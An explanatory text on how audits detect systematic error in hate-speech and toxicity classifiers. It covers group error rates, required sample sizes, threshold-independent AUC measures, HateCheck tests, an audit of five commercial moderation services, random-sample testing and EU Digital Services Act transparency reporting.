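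## How audits detect systematic error

An audit is a planned test of whether a classifier's errors differ between kinds of text. Auditors can compare error rates between groups, change one feature of a text to see whether the decision changes, write test sentences by hand, send large numbers of queries to a closed service, or label a random sample of real posts. Each method misses some errors, so the most convincing audits combine several.

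### Error rates by group

The most direct method is to sort labelled texts by dialect, language, genre or the group they mention, and calculate the false positive and false negative rates for each category. These rates measure the errors users experience, whatever the cause. But the rates can differ because the texts themselves differ. If one group's harmless posts include more borderline cases, a classifier will make more mistakes on them even if it ignores everything that identifies the group.

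Many audits also have too few texts. Suppose a classifier flags 5% of harmless posts in one dialect and 8% in another. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level, an auditor needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.08 × 0.92) / (0.08 − 0.05)² ≈ 1,055

harmless posts in each dialect, where 1.96 corresponds to the significance level and 0.84 to the 80% chance. Harmless posts are easy to find, but false negative rates require harmful ones. By the same formula, telling a 20% miss rate from a 30% one takes about 290 harmful posts per group. If 0.7% of posts are harmful, the auditor would have to label about 41,000 random posts per group to find that many.

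Comparing many groups at once makes chance differences look like bias. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* simulates a system whose true error rate is 10% in each of ten languages. With 100 texts per language, the highest and lowest measured error rates differ by 9.2 percentage points on average, and with 400 texts by 4.6 points. An auditor can check for this by shuffling the results among the languages many times and counting how often chance alone produces a gap at least as large as the observed one. If the test sentences come from templates, the auditor should shuffle whole templates, because a classifier tends to get a template's sentences all right or all wrong.

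### Three measures that don't depend on the threshold

Error rates change with the threshold, and different operators choose different ones. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, therefore use AUC, the chance that a harmful text outscores a harmless one, which was also the measure in the eleven-language test. They calculate three AUCs for each group:

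| Measure | Harmful texts | Harmless texts | What a low value reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | About the group | About the group | The classifier can't tell harmful from harmless texts about this group |
| BPSN AUC ("background positive, subgroup negative") | All others | About the group | Harmless texts about the group score too high, which leads to over-flagging |
| BNSP AUC ("background negative, subgroup positive") | About the group | All others | Harmful texts about the group score too low, which leads to under-detection |

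Borkan and colleagues at Jigsaw applied these measures to an early version of Perspective API, using template sentences. For sentences with the word "homosexual", the subgroup AUC was 0.98 but the BPSN AUC was only 0.43. The model could tell friendly sentences about homosexual people from hostile ones, but it usually gave the friendly ones higher scores than toxic sentences about other people, so no single threshold could work for both groups of sentences. The BPSN AUC rose to 0.91 in a later version trained with extra harmless texts. On real comments, the improvement was mostly limited to short ones.

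These measures are useful because they don't depend on how common harmful texts are in each group, but they don't show what happens at the threshold an operator uses. Surana's reweighting, for example, improved the BPSN AUC for comments mentioning white people but widened the gap in error rate. An audit of a working system therefore needs the error rates as well.

### Why equal error rates can mean unequal trust

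Suppose a classifier flags 80% of harmful posts and 5% of harmless ones in each of two forums. Harmful posts make up 10% of forum A and 2% of forum B.

| Per 1,000 posts | Forum A | Forum B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful posts | 100 | 20 |
| Harmful posts flagged | 80 | 16 |
| Harmless posts flagged | 45 | 49 |
| Chance that a flag is right | 64% | 25% |

The classifier has the same error rates in both forums, so a harmless post has a 5% chance of being flagged in either one. But a moderator should trust the flags much less in forum B. If the platform removes flagged posts automatically, three quarters of its removals there will be mistakes.

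To make flags in forum B right 64% of the time while still catching 80% of harmful posts, the classifier would have to flag only about 0.9% of harmless posts there, and the forums' false positive rates would then be unequal. If two groups have different proportions of harmful posts, a classifier that sometimes flags harmless posts can't have both equal error rates and equally reliable flags. The false positive rate is the better measure of fairness to people who write harmless posts, while a moderator deciding how closely to check each flag needs to know how often flags are right.

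### Changing one feature

A matched pair is two texts that differ in only one respect, such as an identity word or a dialect. The template test for identity words and the audit of rewritten image prompts both used matched pairs. The method is useful because the auditor doesn't need to know the correct label, only that both versions should get the same one.

Hartmann and colleagues audited five commercial services in *Lost in Moderation*. Averaged over the services, "Being Muslim is fun" scored 0.42 and "Being Christian is fun" 0.36. The scores should be equal, which is clear without defining hate speech. With a threshold of 0.5, though, the difference would not matter. "Being Asian is fun" scored 0.21 and "Being White is fun" 0.33, so naming a minority doesn't always raise the score.

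As with swapping party names, this method only detects bias that depends on the changed feature. The change can also alter the meaning. Hartmann and colleagues exchanged "queer" for "straight" and "arabic" for "christian", but "queer" has a history as an insult that "straight" lacks, and "arabic" doesn't name a religion. Different scores for the two versions of such a text may be reasonable.

### Hand-written tests

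*HateCheck* contains 3,728 short English sentences in 29 tests. To decide what to test, the researchers reviewed earlier work and interviewed 21 employees of organisations that deal with online hate. One interviewee complained that moderation systems catch people who quote abuse to criticise it. Eighteen of the tests contain hateful sentences, and the other 11 contain harmless sentences with similar wording, such as "I love immigrants" as a counterpart to "I hate immigrants".

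In late 2020 and early 2021, the researchers tested two BERT models, Perspective's score for identity attacks, and SiftNinja, another commercial service. The BERT models were trained on tweets collected by Davidson and colleagues and by Founta and colleagues.

| Mistake | BERT, Davidson tweets | BERT, Founta tweets | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged harmless swearing | 1.0% | 0.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
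| Flagged reclaimed slurs | 60.5% | 66.7% | 71.6% | 81.5% |
| Flagged counter-speech that quotes hate | 73.4% | 67.1% | 84.4% | 20.2% |
| Flagged counter-speech that refers to hate | 70.9% | 70.2% | 81.6% | 20.6% |
| Flagged negated hate ("No Muslim deserves to die") | 87.2% | 88.0% | 96.2% | 3.8% |
| Missed hateful sentences (all tests) | 24.5% | 34.5% | 10.5% | 91.0% |

All four systems could recognise harmless swearing, but they flagged most reclaimed slurs, and all except SiftNinja flagged most counter-speech. SiftNinja did better on counter-speech only because it flagged very little overall, including hate.

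A newer system has the same weakness. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* reports that the small version of Qwen3Guard, released in 2025, flagged 52% of the reclaimed slurs and about 65% of the counter-speech.

*HateCheck* also includes 421 sentences for each of seven groups, identical apart from the group's name. The BERT model trained on the Davidson tweets misjudged 65% of the sentences about women, compared with 26% to 31% for the other groups. Perspective misjudged about 20% for every group, but it could still treat the groups differently. The sentences include both hateful and harmless ones, so it could miss more hateful sentences about one group and wrongly flag more harmless sentences about another.

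Failing one of these tests shows a weakness, but passing doesn't show that a classifier works well in general. The test sentences average nine words, and the researchers left out humour and other cases where people disagree about what is hateful. That makes the gold labels unusually reliable, but it also removes many of the posts that moderators find hardest. A test suite also can't show how often its kinds of sentence occur in real life. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), which covers ten more languages, omits reclaimed slurs because most of those languages have no direct equivalents. The eleven-language test described earlier therefore can't show whether guard models over-flag reclaimed slurs outside English.

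### An audit of five closed services

Outsiders can test a commercial service by sending it texts and recording the scores. Hartmann and colleagues did this in 2024 with more than five million queries to Perspective, OpenAI's moderation service, Amazon Comprehend, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator and the text moderation in Google's Natural Language API.

Their texts came from four labelled datasets, each with roughly equal numbers of harmful and harmless texts. Civil Comments contains long reader comments, and HateXplain contains short posts. The Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) focuses on stereotypes that posts imply, and ToxiGen consists largely of machine-written statements that express prejudice indirectly. The four samples total about 105,000 texts, so sending each text once to each service takes only about half a million queries. The remaining queries were used to repeat experiments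 and to run tests that altered the texts.

The first experiment measured error rates. Each service returns scores for several categories, such as insult or threat. For each dataset, Hartmann and colleagues chose the categories that fitted best, took the highest score, and counted a text as flagged if it was above 0.5. The first figure in each cell is the share of harmless texts flagged and the second the share of harmful texts missed:

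| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% / 8.1% | 44.2% / 20.0% | 12.9% / 25.1% | 7.2% / 51.9% |
| Google | 58.4% / 1.8% | 76.8% / 4.0% | 50.3% / 22.4% | 39.1% / 35.5% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% / 28.1% | 61.2% / 10.3% | 32.0% / 42.0% | 16.4% / 63.9% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% / 25.6% | 41.1% / 8.9% | 9.0% / 53.4% | 5.6% / about 54% |
| Perspective | 3.3% / 20.9% | 42.3% / 20.6% | 21.8% / 55.0% | 1.2% / 75.4% |

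(Hartmann and colleagues print 33.2% for the harmful ToxiGen texts that OpenAI missed, but their accuracy figure of 70.3% implies about 54%.)

Every service had its highest miss rate on ToxiGen, where the hate is indirect, and its highest false positive rate on HateXplain. Thresholds explain some of these errors. Perspective missed three quarters of the hate in ToxiGen, but its AUC there was 0.83, so a lower threshold would have caught much more of it. Google's AUC on HateXplain was 0.52, barely better than guessing, so no threshold would separate harmful from harmless texts well. Of the five providers, only Perspective offered customers much guidance on choosing a threshold.

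For individual groups, Hartmann and colleagues mainly report "pinned" AUC, which they calculate on a mixture of texts about the group and texts from the whole dataset. It can't separate over-flagging from under-detection. These are averages across the five services:

| Texts about | Civil Comments | HateXplain | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Asian people | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
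| Latino people | 0.83 | – | 0.72 |
| Disabled people | 0.77 | – | 0.73 |
| Jewish people | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Muslims | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Black people | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| LGBTQ people | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.67 |

The services did worst on texts about LGBTQ people in two of the datasets and best on them in the third, so no group was misjudged most in every dataset. Results also varied by service. Google flagged 385 of the 400 ToxiGen texts about Jewish people, although only 200 were hateful. It therefore wrongly flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless texts, a false positive rate of at least 92.5%. OpenAI's pinned AUC for the same texts was 0.86.

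The audit also reports that most services often missed hate against disabled people, and that Microsoft's tended to miss hate against Asian and Latino people. But some of the group samples are small. Civil Comments supplied only 130 texts about Latino people, about 65 of them harmless, far short of the 1,055 needed to detect a three-point gap.

The second experiment swapped identity words in about 35,000 sentences. Words for LGBTQ people raised the score on average for every service. "Gay" had one of the larger effects, raising the score by 0.24 compared with its counterpart. OpenAI's service was the least sensitive to the swaps. Words for Muslims barely changed the scores from Google's service, even though it had done badly on texts about Muslims. Hartmann and colleagues suspect that other words in those texts caused the errors, which swapping identity words would not reveal.

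In the third experiment, the researchers used SHAP, a method that hides parts of a text to estimate how much each word contributes to the score. Two of them then classified about 2,000 of the mistakes on HateXplain and ToxiGen. Depending on the service, between 22% and 53% of the false positives were neutral or descriptive statements about a group. Another 6% to 9% were counter-speech, and up to 10% were reclaimed slurs. Among the hateful texts that the services missed, 19% to 28% were implicit hate, and 8% to 15% referred to their target by an unusual name.

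Hartmann and colleagues conclude that the services over-flag counter-speech and reclaimed slurs. This is plausible given the *HateCheck* results, but it doesn't follow from these percentages. If 9% of false positives are counter-speech, the false positive rate for counter-speech could be high or low, depending on how much of it the services correctly passed.

The team repeated the first two experiments about three months later and got consistent results. The services may have changed since then, so the figures describe them as they were in 2024.

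### Random samples of real posts

The tests above all use texts that somebody chose. *HateDay* instead uses random samples from all the tweets posted on 21 September 2022, with 20,000 tweets for each of eight languages and four English-speaking countries. Three annotators labelled each of the 240,000 tweets, and on average only 0.7% were hateful.

The researchers tested hate speech models using average precision, which is high when a model ranks hateful tweets above the others. The models averaged 9.4% on the random tweets, 40% on older academic datasets and 87.2% on *HateCheck*. They conclude that the usual tests greatly overestimate how well models work in practice.

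That is a fair warning to anyone planning to use these models, but the drop doesn't mean they are nine times worse at recognising hate in real tweets, because average precision depends heavily on how common hate is. A model that ranks texts at random would score about 0.7% on the random tweets and about 69% on the English *HateCheck*, where 69% of the sentences are hateful. Comparisons between countries have the same problem. The best result was 42.9% for India and 9.1% for Kenya, but hate was also about eight times as common in the Indian sample.

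The random sample better shows which errors matter in practice. Among the 50 tweets that the best model for each language or country ranked as most hateful, an average of 32.3% were offensive but not hateful. Other false alarms quoted hate speech without endorsing it. The models disproportionately missed political hate, which made up 66% of all hate in the German sample but is uncommon in most academic datasets.

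Some of those misses may come from differing definitions of hate speech. *HateDay* counts "Greens are vermin" as hate speech, whereas *HateCheck* labels "Death to all capitalists" harmless because capitalists aren't a protected group. A model that applied *HateCheck*'s definition perfectly would appear to miss most of the German hate speech in *HateDay*.

Random samples must also be large to include enough examples of rare harms. The Kenyan sample contained only 31 hateful tweets. If a model missed half of them, its true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to two thirds. Thirty-one tweets are also too few to compare miss rates for hate against different groups within Kenya.

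The models in this test date from 2024 or earlier. On the random Bluesky posts, more than half of Gemini 3.5's flags were right.

### When the gold labels are biased too

Most of these methods compare a classifier's decisions with gold labels, so they miss mistakes the classifier shares with the annotators, as with the tweets in African American English. Borkan and colleagues acknowledge that reliable labels are a significant assumption. They used template sentences whose labels were obvious, and real comments that each had many ratings, but extra ratings can't remove a bias that the raters share.

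Rereading a classifier's apparent errors helps a little to separate its mistakes from mistakes in the labels. Hartmann and colleagues did this and judged 2% to 13% of each service's apparent false positives to be hateful after all, and 7% to 12% of the apparent false negatives to be harmless. They were unsure about another 9% to 18%. A noticeable part of the measured error therefore came from the labels, or was at least open to dispute.

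Auditors can't find most of the bias that labels and classifier share by rereading only the classifier's apparent errors. Suppose annotators wrongly label 100 harmless posts in a dialect as harmful, and the classifier flags 90 of them. Those 90 are counted as successes and the other ten as missed harm. Auditors who reread only the errors will find ten of the 100 bad labels. To find the rest, they also have to relabel a random sample of the decisions that looked correct.

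The new annotators should know the dialect or genre, and they shouldn't see the old label or the classifier's decision. Even then, they may disagree about what counts as harmful. An auditor can calculate the error rates with both the old and new labels. A gap that appears with both sets is stronger evidence of bias than a gap that appears with only one.

Matched pairs avoid part of this problem, but somebody still has to judge whether the two versions deserve the same treatment. That is easy for "Being Muslim is fun", but for a joke translated into another dialect, it may take as much knowledge of the community as labelling the joke would.

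### Why outsiders often can't find the cause

Hartmann and colleagues point out in *Bye Bye Perspective API* that Jigsaw didn't document who the annotators were or how it selected the training texts. Without that information, outsiders could measure how Perspective treated African American English but couldn't tell whether over-flagging came from the annotators, their instructions or the choice of texts.

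Even where part of the process is public, it only suggests a cause. Jigsaw's public definition of a toxic comment requires it to be both rude and likely to drive people away, but the annotation instructions required only one of the two. This could have led annotators to label friendly swearing as toxic even if they thought it would drive nobody away. Outsiders can't test that explanation because they lack the access needed to relabel the training texts under the stricter definition and retrain the model.

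SHAP can show that the word "gay" raised a comment's score, but not why. The cause could be prejudiced annotators or a training set in which most comments containing the word were abusive.

*HateCheck* gives slightly more evidence about the cause, because it tests two BERT models that differ only in their training data. The model trained on the Davidson tweets correctly classified 17 of 19 reclaimed uses of the N-word as non-hateful, while the one trained on the Founta tweets got none right. The training data must therefore matter, but the two datasets differ in their annotators, guidelines and sampling, so the comparison can't show which of these made the difference.

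Undocumented technical limits can also look like bias. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit its documentation didn't mention. If abuse in one genre tends to come late in long posts, an auditor could easily conclude that the model misjudges the genre when it never processed the abusive part.

An operator can respond to a gap without knowing its cause, for example by sending flagged posts in the affected dialect to moderators who speak it. But the developer needs to know the cause to decide whether to hire different annotators, rewrite the guidelines or collect other texts.

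### What European platforms have to publish

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online services to publish some of the information that auditors need. Since February 2024, services have had to report on their moderation at least once a year. According to the European Commission, the reports should include the accuracy and error rate of automated moderation systems.

Early reports were hard to compare because services could choose their own format. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) introduced standard templates, which the largest platforms first had to use for the second half of 2025. These platforms report twice a year, and their first reports in the new format were due in late February 2026, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026).

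The templates collect data by type of content, EU country and month, according to Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules*. They also cover how many decisions were automated, how accurate the automated systems were, and how many internal appeals succeeded. Checkstep, which sells moderation software, adds that the largest platforms must break down their automated actions by language and that they published a second round of reports in August 2026.

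The accuracy figures therefore allow some comparison between languages, but the DSA requires them only for the official languages of EU countries, which don't include Arabic or Hindi. A breakdown by country doesn't fill this gap, because it combines Arabic speakers in Germany with everyone else there. Neither breakdown separates dialects, or posts about Muslims from posts about Christians.

An audit's results also depend on how "error rate" is defined. If a platform reports the share of its automated removals that were wrong, the figure will be higher in languages where a smaller share of posts is harmful, as in forum B, even if the classifier wrongly removes the same share of harmless posts in every language. Estimating that second share, the false positive rate, would also require a sample of the posts that the platform left up.

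Outsiders can't check the labels behind the totals in transparency reports without seeing the posts. Snap's *Den Europæiske Union DSA-gennemsigtighedsrapport* (2026), for example, provides separate tables for appeals and automated moderation. Tables like these can show how many decisions a platform reversed, but not whether the affected posts share a dialect or a reclaimed slur.

Appeal outcomes are even less suitable for comparing groups. Users can take disputes to independent bodies outside the courts. According to eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*, these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 cases involving platforms such as Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the disputes they resolved. Like the appeals by Facebook's advertisers, these cases aren't a random sample of all decisions.

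Success rates can also differ between languages when error rates don't. In this invented example, every appeal gets the right answer, but users of language B seldom appeal against wrongful removals because the instructions are poorly translated:

| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Automated removals | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrongful removals | 100 | 100 |
| Appeals against wrongful removals | 50 | 10 |
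| Appeals against justified removals | 45 | 45 |
| Share of appeals that succeed | 53% | 18% |

The platform makes the same number of mistakes in both languages, but its moderation looks far more accurate in language B because it corrects only a tenth of its wrongful removals there. A random sample of removals, relabelled by people who know each language, would show that the error rates are equal.
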